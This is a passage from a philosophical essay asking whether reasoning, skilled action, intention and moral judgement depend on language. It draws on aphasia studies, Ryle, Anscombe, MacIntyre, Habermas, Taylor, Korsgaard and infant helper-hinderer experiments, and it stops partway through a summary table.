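Kean and colleagues explain that they tested only two patients because such severe aphasia is rare. People with milder aphasia would have been easier to test, but the results would have been less informative because they might have reasoned with their remaining language. Two cases are enough to refute the claim that nobody can discover abstract rules without sentences, but they can't show how most people discover them, since the patients may have developed a different way after their brain damage. The scans make this less likely, because they show that healthy people also rely mainly on areas outside the language network.

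Critics of the *Nature* review emphasise the many patients who do less well. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) cite evidence that people with aphasia have trouble with supposedly nonverbal reasoning. They also have trouble attending to one feature of a thing and ignoring the rest, for example in seeing that cherries and bricks are both red. Other studies have found that patients with worse language do worse on some reasoning tasks.

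Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so a stroke can damage both. Patients with larger strokes would then tend to lose more of both abilities, even if neither depended on the other. The correlations therefore can't show that reasoning needs language. But language might still make reasoning easier without being necessary for it, which would produce the same correlations. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare patients with similar damage to reasoning areas but different damage to language areas.

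Psychologists can also interfere with language temporarily. A volunteer might sort shapes by a hidden rule while repeating syllables aloud, which makes it hard for her to talk to herself. Lupyan and colleagues report that such interference makes people worse at learning rules and at attending to particular features, and note that patients with aphasia have similar difficulties.

Kean and colleagues say that such a result is informative only if the experiment also includes an equally hard nonverbal distraction, such as tapping out a rhythm, because the volunteer might do worse simply from being busy. The verbal distraction must harm the sorting more than the tapping does, and the tapping must be able to disrupt some other task. They say that many experiments don't meet these conditions. They also point out that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas for hearing and producing speech,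 not those that deal with words and grammar.

The demand for a matched distraction is fair. The objection about syllables is less damaging than it looks, because it also weakens experiments in which interference has no effect. If repeating syllables leaves the language network free, a volunteer who sorts normally while doing it may still be using words. Repeating syllables also occupies the areas that produce speech, which is what a test should do if the theory is that people reason by saying things to themselves.

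### Does language create thoughts?

The linguist Jeffrey Watumull (2024) rejects the framing of this debate. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, he argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing ones that already exist. He quotes a remark attributed to a child called Alice: "How can I know what I think till I see what I say?" Many writers will recognise the experience, but it shows at most that putting a thought into words can change or complete it, which a sketch can also do for an architect.

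Watumull answers the evidence from aphasia with Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is a person's knowledge of a language, and performance, which is her use of it. Someone can lose the ability to read and still know English. Watumull says that patients with aphasia who cannot use their language in tests may likewise still have it, and that it may still be structuring their thoughts.

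However, people who can't read show that they know English by talking. S.A. and G.S. had severe difficulty both producing and understanding sentences, so the only remaining sign of a hidden competence in English would be their ability to reason. Whether reasoning requires such a competence is the point in dispute.

Watumull has a further answer, because by "language" he means a general capacity for building structures out of words, musical notes or numbers, not just languages like English or French. On this definition, G.S. was using language when he reversed a list of digits. But then Watumull doesn't disagree with Kean and colleagues about the patients, who could no longer build structures out of English words but could still build them out of numbers. His proposal resembles Fodor's inner code.

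Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, goes further and treats research on aphasia as evidence that Fodor was right. The patients show that something other than English sentences can support reasoning, but it need not be a code. Kean and colleagues favour a version of the code hypothesis but also mention that people may reason by imagining a situation in space or by fitting a problem to a remembered pattern. Their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

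The *Nature* review also argues against the idea that we think in ordinary sentences, because sentences are often ambiguous and thoughts don't seem to be. "The bank is closed" could refer to a financial bank or a flooded riverside path, but a woman who says it silently to herself already knows which she means. A defender of vehicle dependence can reply that her intention settles the meaning, but then the thought includes more than the words.

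### People without an inner voice

Some people, including one of Hurlburt's subjects, report hardly any inner speech, which would be surprising if people reasoned in silent sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude from such differences between people that inner speech can't be strictly necessary for thinking.

Watumull calls this inference invalid, because people may be using language without noticing. He cites a story from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose own manuscripts were full of corrections. Bertrand Russell once showed Popper a manuscript with many pages that had no corrections. Popper guessed that Russell had tried out and rejected as many sentences as Popper did, only faster and perhaps unconsciously.

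Watumull is right that people who report no inner speech may still think in unconscious sentences. But his claim that people constantly talk to themselves also relies on introspection, which can't show that they reason by doing so. Differences in inner speech are therefore weak evidence for or against the view that reasoning takes place in language. They do count against the narrower claim that people must consciously talk to themselves to reason.

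### Learning to reason without a language

S.A. and G.S. had spoken English for decades before they lost it, so their success doesn't show whether people need language to acquire an ability in the first place. The Psychologist made this point about Varley's earlier patients, and Kean and colleagues make it about their own results. For the same reason, the success of S.A. and G.S. doesn't count against Davidson's claim of constitutive dependence.

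Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. Some of these children spend years with little or no language they can perceive, although families often invent their own gestures, known as homesign. The *Nature* review reports that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations between things and follow chains of causes. Lupyan and colleagues stress that the same group has difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds. The two accounts are compatible, because the review also says that language deprivation is harmful and delays some kinds of reasoning. Together they suggest that people can acquire a good deal of reasoning without a conventional language, though some kinds are harder to acquire.

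Understanding false belief is among the hardest abilities to acquire. Lupyan and colleagues cite a study of deaf adults who had seen people search in the wrong place all their lives. Gagne and Coppola (2017) concluded from it that observing social life does not lead to this understanding without linguistic input. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that people mostly learn what others think by being told. Yet PH, who had learned a language and then lost much of its grammar, could still reason about false beliefs. The two results are consistent with people needing language to develop this understanding but not as the medium for reasoning with it.

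Siegal and colleagues (2001), in *Mind over grammar*, concluded from studies of deaf children that knowing grammar is not enough for reasoning about other minds. A child who starts to sign late may learn to build sentences but still have missed years of conversation about what people want, know and wrongly believe. Missing that conversation, rather than grammar, may cause the child's difficulty in reasoning about other minds. But the child will also have missed many other things that parents explain, so it is difficult to identify which loss is responsible.

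The deaf adults also matter to two earlier disputes. If they have trouble understanding false beliefs after decades of watching people, it is a little more likely that the 15-month-old infants who seemed to understand them were tracking something simpler. The adults' difficulty also suggests that Davidson was right that a full concept of belief depends on language, at least developmentally. But it doesn't support his claim that having beliefs requires that concept, because these adults obviously have beliefs, as do the children who fail the puppet test.

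Exact numbers are a similar case. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found that people without number words struggle with exact numbers even if they live among people who count. Lupyan and colleagues cite this research to answer the objection that speakers of Pirahã may do badly at matching sticks to balls only because they have little use for exact numbers. Number words could help people either while they are thinking about exact numbers or earlier, when they are learning to. Varley's study supports the second explanation, because the three men in it could calculate exactly despite their aphasia.

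Even so, people may not need number words to acquire exact numbers. They might instead acquire them by learning to use tally marks or an abacus. Lupyan and colleagues think that words are valuable because they preserve the discoveries of earlier generations. Very few people could invent a system of counting, but a child can learn one in a year or two. It is therefore reasonable to say that people normally depend on language to develop exact number, though it remains open whether another set of symbols could replace it.

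Fedorenko and colleagues are more sceptical that children need language to develop reasoning. They accept that teaching children or apes a word or symbol for "same" can help them solve problems about relations. But they argue that the language network is already separate from the areas for reasoning in young children, which would be surprising if early thinking relied on language. Their evidence comes from children of about four, who have been talking for two years or more, and they say it is still an open question what these areas do before a child learns to talk. A child might also need words to learn an idea but then store it elsewhere in the brain, just as she can learn what a giraffe is from a picture without thinking in pictures from then on.

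### Fluent language with weak reasoning

People can also have good language and reason poorly. In their *Nature* review, Fedorenko and her co-authors give the example of people with Williams syndrome, who they say have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language. They answer doubts about how good this language is by pointing out that people with subtle difficulties can still process word meanings and build sentences, the abilities that are supposed to make thought possible. That answer is reasonable for adults with the syndrome, but it does not show that their language developed independently of their other abilities.

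The review makes the same claim about Down syndrome, which is surprising because many people with the condition have particular difficulty with grammar. It also mentions schizophrenia, where researchers disagree about whether language is intact. Better examples are adults who have trouble reasoning after a brain injury but appear to have full command of their language. They are the counterparts of S.A. and G.S. because they had both abilities and lost one.

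These cases show that someone can speak fluently and still reason much less well than most speakers. They bear on whether language is sufficient for reasoning, not on any of the four kinds of dependence. They are consistent with Ludwig's argument that every speaker is a thinker, because a woman who can't solve a matrix puzzle may still believe that her bus is late, infer that she will miss lunch, and phone her sister to say so.

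## Does skilled and purposeful action depend on words?

After his brain damage, G.S. could follow a rule for rearranging numbers that he could not put into an English sentence. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that skilled people routinely follow rules without putting them into words, even when they could. He rejected what he called the intellectualist legend. A clown who tumbles on purpose may move exactly like a clumsy man who trips, but according to the legend, the clown's tumble is skilful because he was thinking about how to do it. If such thinking consisted of silent sentences, skill would depend on words.

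### Ryle's regress

Ryle's best-known objection is that the legend would make intelligent action impossible:

1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a rule or truth about how to do it, and must consider it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before considering the rule she must consider another rule, about how to consider the first, and so on without end.
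4. Nobody can complete an endless series of such steps, so nobody ever does anything intelligently.

The conclusion is plainly false, and it is hard to deny that people can consider a rule stupidly, so Ryle rejects the requirement to consider a rule before acting.

Suppose a baker's apprentice has learned to stop kneading when the dough springs back. She has also learned maxims about wet dough and cold kitchens, and she has to recognise which of them matters now. If recognising this took a further maxim, she would need another to apply that one, and so on without end, so she could never act. Ryle allowed that the thinking might be very quick, as Bengson and Moffett (2011) note in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, but she couldn't finish an endless series however quickly she thought.

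The argument allows that people sometimes consult rules. Bengson and Moffett point out that many people recite a rhyme about which way to turn a bolt before they unscrew it, and the rhyme may well stop them from turning it the wrong way. But they don't need a second rhyme to remind them when to recite the first. The argument is especially strong for talking, which is itself a skill, because a speaker who had to prepare every sensible remark with an earlier silent one could never begin.

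People usually follow rules before anyone writes them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes his remark that there were "reasoners before Aristotle and strategists before Clausewitz". Ryle treated using a stated rule as a separate skill, which we demand of some people and not others. For example, a good driver has to change gear at the right time, but doesn't have to be able to say when that is unless they teach driving.

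### Is know-how knowledge of a fact?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a form of intellectualism in "Knowing How" (2001). In their view, a woman knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows to be a way for her to swim. They argue partly from grammar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers the question of how she could make it. Critics reply that other languages work differently. Russian, for example, has a verb for knowing how, *umet'*, that never introduces a question or a statement of fact. But this dispute is about the words people use to report a skill, which a skilled person need not have in mind.

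Stanley and Williamson answer the regress by arguing that only intentional actions draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, but a clumsy man who falls by accident doesn't. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without intentionally considering that fact. If she can consider it unintentionally, doing so requires no know-how, and the regress stops. Carl Ginet had already argued in 1975 that people can act on their knowledge of a fact without considering it at all. Someone who turns the knob and pushes to leave a room shows that she knows this will open the door, although she may not have put that thought into words, silently or aloud.

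The encyclopedia reports Noë's suggestion in *Against intellectualism* (2005) that the driver may consider the light intentionally but unconsciously. It is unclear why anyone should think this happens whenever people use what they know. Brian Weatherson's version of the regress is harder to answer. He argues that using the right fact at the right moment can be intelligent even if it isn't intentional, as when a driver remembers to check her blind spot. The apprentice's choice between maxims is like this. An intellectualist can say that her choice shows what she knows, as a tree's rings show its age, even though no further knowledge guided the choice. That stops the regress but seems to allow that a choice can be intelligent without knowledge guiding it, which is close to Ryle's own view.

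Neither side of this dispute thinks that skilled people must talk to themselves. Some scholars think Ryle wanted to show only that people can act on knowledge without first contemplating it. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, accepts that they can. He argues that critics find intellectualism surprising because they wrongly assume that knowledge of facts is contemplative by nature, when it can be involved directly in action.

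The theory has more difficulty with people who know the relevant fact and still lack the skill. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells her pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil correctly believes her but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson reply that to know how to swim, he must know that way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation". *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* illustrates the phrase with Sue, who has read many books about cycling but never ridden a bicycle, and John, who has ridden for years. Both know that a certain way of riding is a way to ride, but only John knows it practically.

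Critics suspect that "knows it practically" just means "knows how to do it", which would make the theory circular. Carlotta Pavese answers by comparing this kind of knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already carry out. John's way of thinking about cycling would similarly break it down into things he can already do. The comparison makes the theory clearer, but the steps need not be sentences of English. For example, most cyclists don't know that they begin a left turn by steering slightly to the right.

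Intellectualism therefore doesn't make skill depend on language unless knowing facts does. Someone could combine it with Davidson's view and argue that skill is knowledge of a fact, that knowledge requires belief, and that belief requires language. It would follow that a baby who has learned to drink from a cup doesn't know how to do it. An intellectualist might reply that the baby merely has an ability, because intellectualists, as Bengson and Moffett explain, distinguish skills sharply from abilities. That reply is plausible for a spider spinning its first web, but less so for a baby who spilled her milk last week and now tilts the cup more slowly. It seems more reasonable to give up the claim that belief requires language.

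The pupil's case also shows that words are not enough for skill. He understands the instructor, but further sentences might not help him much until he gets into the water. Ryle said that teachers can impart truths but can only inculcate procedures. The apprentice can learn the maxim about dough in a minute but may need fifty loaves to learn how springy dough feels. Language helps because she knows from the maxim what to feel for, which she would probably take longer to find out by herself.

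### Anscombe's question

Being able to bring something about is different from knowing how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she taps on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him, apparently because she can't do it intentionally. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. So if a cat stalks a bird intentionally, it knows how to stalk.

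Elizabeth Anscombe, a pupil of Wittgenstein, offered a test for intentional action in *Intention* (1957). An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, understood as a request for a reason for acting. If Joe asks Susie why she is tapping and she says, "I didn't know I was," she rejects the question, so her tapping is not intentional. But if he asks why she is doodling and she says, "No particular reason," she accepts the question, so her doodling is intentional. Anscombe compares this to asking how much money someone has in his pocket, where "none" is a good answer.

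The test applies to actions under descriptions. If a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

Anscombe didn't conclude that intentional action depends constitutively on language, as it would if the test required the agent to reply. A cat creeping across a lawn towards a blackbird can't answer or reject any question. But she observed that people describe the cat just as they describe intentional action: they say that *in* crouching and slinking along, it is stalking a bird. Someone else can therefore answer "Why is it crouching?" on the cat's behalf.

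Anscombe denied that the cat can express its intention. Wittgenstein had suggested that anyone who wants to see the natural expression of an intention should look at a cat stalking a bird. Anscombe replied that one might as well say that a stalling car expresses its being about to stop. She thought that people express intentions by convention, typically by saying what they are going to do. Österman is closer to Wittgenstein and argues that the cat's intention consists in its stalking and is not a hidden state that explains the stalking. Denying that the intention explains anything seems too strong, because a neighbour who wonders why the cat has frozen on the lawn finds an explanation when she notices the blackbird.

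Observers can identify an agent's intentions only roughly unless the agent can answer questions about them. They can tell that a cat crossing a lawn is after a blackbird if it changes direction when the bird hops to the wall. But if the bird had woken the cat that morning, they could hardly discover whether the cat meant to catch it for that reason. A person could tell them the reason. So at least our evidence about an agent's precise intentions depends on language.

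### MacIntyre's dolphins

An animal might have purposes without having reasons. Hacker says there are reasons why an animal acts as it does, but it *has* reasons only in a very tenuous sense. Alasdair MacIntyre disagrees in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), using dolphins as his main example. First Things' *Still Waiting for Benedict* quotes his account of what makes something an agent's reason, mainly to criticize the prose. On this account, the fact that an action will bring about a certain result is an agent's reason for doing it if she judges that it will, and would not do it if she judged otherwise, unless it also served some other good she was aiming at.

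This account doesn't mention words. Suppose a dolphin drives fish towards a sandbank and gives up when it finds a channel through the sand. It seems to have judged that the sandbank would trap the fish, and to have stopped because it changed that judgement. But its change of behaviour doesn't establish that it judged anything, since Davidson's missile also changes course when its target does, and the missile has no reasons.

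MacIntyre thinks dolphins can tell true from false without having words for either. Österman explains that, in MacIntyre's view, a dolphin can see that an earlier belief was false and change it. MacIntyre argues that if nobody could do this before learning to talk, it would be hard to explain how we come to use the words "true" and "false" as we do. Davidson held that understanding the difference between true and false comes with language. MacIntyre's argument is more convincing for children, who go on to learn the words, than for dolphins, where the evidence has to come from behaviour. Humanum Review's *I Am My Animal Body* explains that MacIntyre calls such animals "prelinguistic" rather than "nonlinguistic" because they can recognise and classify things in ways that people still rely on after learning to speak.

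White (2013), in *Humans and Dolphins*, finds MacIntyre's discussion of dolphins unintentionally centred on humans. The term "prelinguistic" does invite that complaint, since it wrongly suggests that dolphins are on their way to becoming speakers. But MacIntyre's main point does not depend on the term. Someone who reflects on her reasons must already have them. If nothing could be her reason until she had evaluated it, she would also need a reason for evaluating it as she did, which would lead to a regress much like Ryle's.

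In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley makes the more modest claim that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting in particular contexts without full conceptual abilities. For a reason to be the animal's own, the animal must be able to make mistakes, and its reasons must be connected to some extent. But it need not be able to use every piece of information in every inference. A cat that goes through a gap under a fence to reach birds would still have a reason for doing so even if it never thought of using the gap to escape from a dog.

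MacIntyre thinks that a creature needs language to evaluate its reasons or distance itself from its present desires, and that dolphins have not reached this stage. mpianalto (2013), in *Reflection, Language, and Animals*, finds no specific argument for this claim. The claim needs one, because some animals can resist a present desire. Boysen and Berntson (1995) let chimpanzees point to one of two dishes of sweets and then gave them the other dish. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger helping, and so kept getting the smaller one. When the researchers replaced the sweets with numerals the chimpanzees had learned, they managed to point to the smaller number.

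Symbols apparently helped these chimpanzees to resist the sweets, which partly supports MacIntyre, although a few numerals are far less than a language. Yet Rosati and colleagues (2007) found that, even without symbols, chimpanzees would often wait two minutes for a larger helping of food rather than take a smaller one at once. Resisting a desire is also easier than asking whether it is worth satisfying. Bermúdez's claim that only speakers can examine the structure of their thoughts might supply the argument that MacIntyre left out, but G.S.'s diagrams count against it.

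### The cat and the promise

Last June, Ruth promised her neighbour Tom that she would sit with him in hospital on the day of his operation, 4 May, if his daughter couldn't come. His daughter can't come. On the morning of 4 May, Ruth would much rather stay in bed, but she gets up at six and catches the bus.

Ruth and the cat on the lawn each have a goal and adjust to obstacles. The cat goes round the flower bed when the blackbird moves, and Ruth gets off the bus and walks when the road is closed. If Ryle is right, neither needs to consult a rule at each step. Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to what both of them do, though only Ruth can answer it.

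The cat, however, is after something it can see, whereas Ruth can see nothing from her bedroom that shows this is the right morning. For most of the year she did nothing about the promise and rarely thought of it, yet it affected her other choices. In January, for example, she turned down a cheap holiday in the first week of May. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman stressed that someone who has settled on a plan rules out options that conflict with it.

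Hacker and Kenny would both say that only a speaker could have such a plan. But the behaviour of some birds makes it hard to distinguish speakers from other animals merely by how far ahead they act. Raby and colleagues (2007) kept scrub-jays in each of two compartments on alternate mornings, and gave them breakfast in only one. When the jays unexpectedly had a chance to store nuts in the evening, they stored more in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. Hacker can call this preparing rather than planning, but the birds seem to be providing for a hunger they don't yet feel.

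Still, the jays were providing for the next morning, and they needed only to connect a place with being hungry there. Ruth's promise is about a single day eleven months away, so she relies on having learned to count and name days, as did the wife who expected her husband on Wednesday.

The condition that Tom's daughter can't come adds a further difficulty. The cat also acts conditionally in one sense, since it will pounce if the bird turns its back, but it only has to respond when that happens. Ruth has to consider in advance something that may never happen, and she can ring the daughter in April to find out. An animal might manage this for a few familiar possibilities. But being able to make a plan depend on any condition two people agree on very plausibly requires words or other symbols that they can combine freely.

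The case for constitutive dependence is strongest for the promise itself. Austin classed promising as something people do *by* saying something. When Ruth promised, she gave Tom a claim on her that he didn't have before, and only he could release her from it. She wasn't reporting or predicting her behaviour. If she had only intended to go, she could have changed her mind without wronging him. Likewise, a cat wrongs no one by losing interest in a bird, and a dog can wait at the gate every evening for years without having promised to.

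People can promise with a nod or a handshake, but only where both parties understand the gesture as a promise. Anscombe was willing to count such conventional movements as part of language. A harder case is two climbers who have held each other's rope all morning. Each may owe it to the other not to walk off, although neither has said or signalled anything. But it would be odd to call this a promise, and nobody could say whether the obligation covered the following weekend. By using words, Ruth and Tom could settle exactly what she owed him, on which day and under what condition.

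Keeping a promise is different from making one. Suppose that Ruth has a stroke in the winter and can no longer produce or understand sentences. She has already drawn a hospital bed in the 4 May square of her calendar, with Tom's daughter and a question mark beside it. That day she sees that the daughter's car isn't outside Tom's house, and she goes to the hospital. She has kept her promise, even though she can't say why she is there. A nurse might not know whether Ruth came because of the promise or because she is fond of Tom, but if Ruth took the calendar page from her handbag and pointed to the drawing, the nurse could probably tell.

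## Does ethical judgement require language?

Ruth kept her promise to Tom even though she could no longer say she had made one. It is harder to tell whether she still judged that staying away would be wrong or only felt drawn to the hospital. Several philosophers have argued that moral judgement requires language, though they disagree about what language adds.

### Speech and justice

Aristotle, in *Politics*, gives a short argument while explaining why people are more political than bees:

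1. Other animals perceive pleasure and pain and signal them to one another with their voices, but they go no further.
2. Speech can set out what is useful or harmful, and therefore also what is just or unjust.
3. Nature makes nothing in vain, and has given speech only to people.
4. So only people have a sense of justice, and sharing this sense makes a family or a state.

Aristotle doesn't explain why talking about what is useful should lead to justice, but an example suggests a reason. Two shepherds share a well in a dry summer. If one shepherd's dog shoves the other's away from the trough, the shoved dog can yelp, but that shows only that something hurts now. The shepherds can say how much water is left, when the rains usually come and how many sheep each has. Once they can compare what each stands to lose, they can ask whether they are dividing the water fairly.

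People plausibly need language to settle questions of justice together, but it is less clear that someone needs it to notice an injustice. Aristotle says that speech is for setting out the just and the unjust, which suggests that people use words to share a sense of justice they have by nature. He also infers what other animals lack from the purpose of human speech, an inference few biologists would now accept.

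The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes language part of what it is for a moral rule to be justified. As Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, explains, Habermas thinks that speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by the norms they share with their hearers, and that they mean it. Hearers can challenge any of these claims. Applied to morality, the argument goes like this:

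1. Someone who calls an action wrong claims that a valid norm forbids it, and must be ready to defend that claim.
2. A norm is valid only if everyone does or could approve of it as a participant in a discussion.
3. People can take part in such a discussion only by using language.
4. So only creatures with language can claim that an action is wrong, or show that it is.

Suppose the residents of a block of flats agree that nobody may use the washing machine after 9 p.m. A nurse who works late objects that she can never wash her uniforms. For Habermas, the rule's validity is in doubt until the others answer her objection or change the rule, even if everyone obeys it in the meantime.

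This is a good account of what people owe each other when they make rules. But the principle also accepts norms that everyone *could* approve of. A rule against shaking babies seems valid even though no baby can discuss it, and it was presumably valid before anyone argued about it. A man who snatches a baby from someone who is shaking her may be responding to the wrong without claiming anything. Habermas's argument is about making and defending moral claims, so it doesn't show that responding to a wrong requires making one. He also doesn't think that words are enough. Monti points out that a claim to rightness depends on the speaker's relationships with people who share her social world, and that she shows her sincerity by acting consistently with what she says.

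### Judging one's own desires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor looks for the role of language inside a single person's deliberation. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), he distinguishes between weighing desires by their strength and ranking them by their worth. A woman who swims before lunch because she would enjoy lunch more afterwards is only weighing them. If she keeps a rumour to herself because passing it on would be spiteful, she is judging one of her desires to be base, however strong it is. Taylor calls this strong evaluation, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

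1. A moral agent ranks her desires as worthy or base.
2. She can see a desire as base only by contrast with something better, as cowardice contrasts with courage.
3. She can draw such contrasts only if she has words that articulate them.
4. So a moral agent needs language.

Taylor thinks that these words can change desires as well as label them. In a symposium published by Syndicate, Linh Mac explains Taylor's distinction between describing and articulating. Calling the sea tempestuous doesn't change it, but a woman's emotions can shift as she finds words for them. Similarly, a man who wants to leave a party before his former wife arrives may wonder whether he is being tactful or cowardly. If he settles on "cowardly", he will probably become ashamed of wanting to leave, and the desire may weaken.

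But the man was uneasy before he thought of the word, and his unease helped him choose it. Taylor allows that people have a partly formed sense of what is important before they articulate it. In *The Language Animal* (2016), he also counts gesture and bodily style as ways of expressing meaning. A boy who copies his sister's steady walk past a growling dog may be contrasting courage with fear before he can name either. Taylor's argument is therefore more convincing for fine distinctions, such as the one between tact and cowardice, than for every judgement that one desire is better than another.

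The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from reflection. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) has four main steps:

1. Other animals act on their perceptions and desires without asking whether they should.
2. A person can notice an impulse, step back from it and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
3. Once she has asked, she needs to endorse the impulse or reject it, and in doing so she governs herself.
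4. Morality requires this self-government, so only creatures that can step back are moral agents.

None of these steps involves language. To conclude that ethical judgement requires language, someone would have to add a premise such as Bermúdez's claim that only speakers can examine their own thoughts. That premise is doubtful, because G.S. tested and rejected hypotheses about number rules after losing his grammar. People may also assess an impulse by picturing where it leads. For example, a father about to slap his son might imagine the boy's face afterwards and lower his hand. Korsgaard could reply that the image only gave him a stronger opposing impulse, and that he has not yet asked which impulse is a good reason to act. That may be right, but it isn't obvious that he would need words to ask this.

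Korsgaard doesn't deny moral importance to creatures that can't reflect. She writes in the same book that an animal's cries can give people reasons, just as a person's words can.

### Kindness without reflection

Mark Rowlands, a Welsh philosopher, argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that Korsgaard and others ask too much. He distinguishes moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, from moral subjects, who can act for moral reasons. In his view, some animals are moral subjects but not moral agents:

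1. Some emotions, such as compassion, are responses to morally important facts, such as another creature's suffering.
2. These emotions can fit the facts or be misguided, even if whoever feels them can't state the facts.
3. Some animals have such emotions and act on them.
4. So some animals act for moral reasons on which they can't reflect.

Iain Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues (2006) reported that when an elephant they called Eleanor collapsed in a Kenyan reserve, Grace, an elephant from another family, used her tusks to lift Eleanor back onto her feet. Eleanor soon fell again, and Grace stayed and kept pushing her.

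A follower of Korsgaard will say that an impulse made Grace help, so she deserves no credit for it. Rowlands asks why reflection should make any difference. A woman who thinks "I shouldn't be so angry" didn't choose that thought any more than she chose her anger. If impulses control creatures, thoughts about impulses may control them too, and reflecting on those thoughts only repeats the problem. Rowlands calls the belief that higher-order thoughts escape this problem the "miracle of the meta".

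Korsgaard reasonably answers that people who reflect are looking for a reason, not waiting for another impulse to move them. Reflection also helps people correct kindness that does harm, as when a visitor stops giving sweets to a child with diabetes. This shows why reflection is valuable, but it doesn't show that the visitor's kindness responded to nothing morally important before he reflected.

Rowlands's claim about what animals feel is harder to establish. Jules Masserman and colleagues (1964) let rhesus monkeys pull chains for food, then changed the chain that gave more food so that pulling it also shocked another monkey. Most of the monkeys came to avoid that chain, and one stopped pulling either chain for twelve days. They may have cared about the other monkey, or only disliked its screams. The researchers could have tried to separate these motives by adding a switch that shut out the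 sight and sound of the other monkey but didn't stop the shock. A monkey that pressed the switch and went back to eating was probably not acting out of concern for the other monkey. Few ethics committees would now approve the experiment.

### Wrongs without a name

Some of the best evidence that moral meaning can come before words comes from fluent speakers. In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job after her boss repeatedly made sexual advances, including what a later account calls "unwanted kisses". She joined a group of women led by Lin Farley, and they found that many of them had similar stories. According to Mac, the women preferred "sexual harassment" to "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" because it covered a range of persistent behaviour, both subtle and unsubtle.

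This is a central example in Matthew Congdon's *Moral Articulation*, the book under discussion in Syndicate's symposium. Congdon speaks of discursive breakdown when someone senses that something matters morally but can't say what it is. His case against the view that all moral meaning comes from language can be put in steps:

1. People sometimes sense a wrong that none of their words fits.
2. This sense guides their search for a word, because it leads them to reject words that don't fit.
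3. It couldn't guide the search if it depended on already having the right word.
4. So some moral meaning exists before anyone has articulated it.

Kristina Gehrman accepts this, and adds that she struggled to put into words what her first child meant to her, and struggled again with her second. Mac is more cautious. She distinguishes someone who can't think of a suitable word that exists from someone whose language has no such word. She also thinks Congdon risks exaggerating how little people understand before they have the new word, since Wood could already say the kisses were unwanted.

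Mac's point about the kisses limits what the example shows. Wood lacked one concept, but she had "boss", "job" and "unwanted", which may have helped her notice that something was wrong. Her case shows that a speaker's moral sense can go beyond her present vocabulary, but not that a creature with no vocabulary could have the same sense.

Congdon borrows Taylor's idea that articulating something transforms it, so that words do more than label what people already feel. The term "sexual harassment" changed how people understood related ideas such as coercion. Gehrman argues that new moral concepts also let people choose actions they couldn't have considered before. For example, a woman in 1970 could complain about her boss, but she couldn't set out to report sexual harassment. In his reply to Gehrman, Congdon concedes that such changes can also be for the worse, because people may remake their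 lives to fit a distorted concept.

### Infants, helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether infants who could not yet talk preferred a helper to a hinderer. The infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third shape pushed it down. When an experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer.

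The science journalist Jason Goldman quotes the researchers' claim that the infants' evaluations share a crucial component with genuine moral judgements: the infants had no stake in what happened, because nobody had helped or hindered them.

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced when it reached the top, and the infants may have liked whichever shape they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) with experiments that set bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

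Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure and still found no preference. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues organised a much larger attempt, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), in which 37 laboratories followed a single plan registered in advance. They tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. About 49% of those who saw the social version chose the helper. The others saw shapes push an object without eyes up or down the hill, and about 56% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

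In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants at home, over a video call, a toy bear that drops its ball. One rabbit rolls the ball back and another runs off with it. The researchers then measured how long the infants looked at each rabbit. The infants looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6.

| Study | Age | Measure | Infants who favoured the helper |
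|---|---|---|---|
| *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* | 6 and 10 months | Reaching, hill scene | 26 of 28 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 months | Reaching, hill scene | 16 of 32 |
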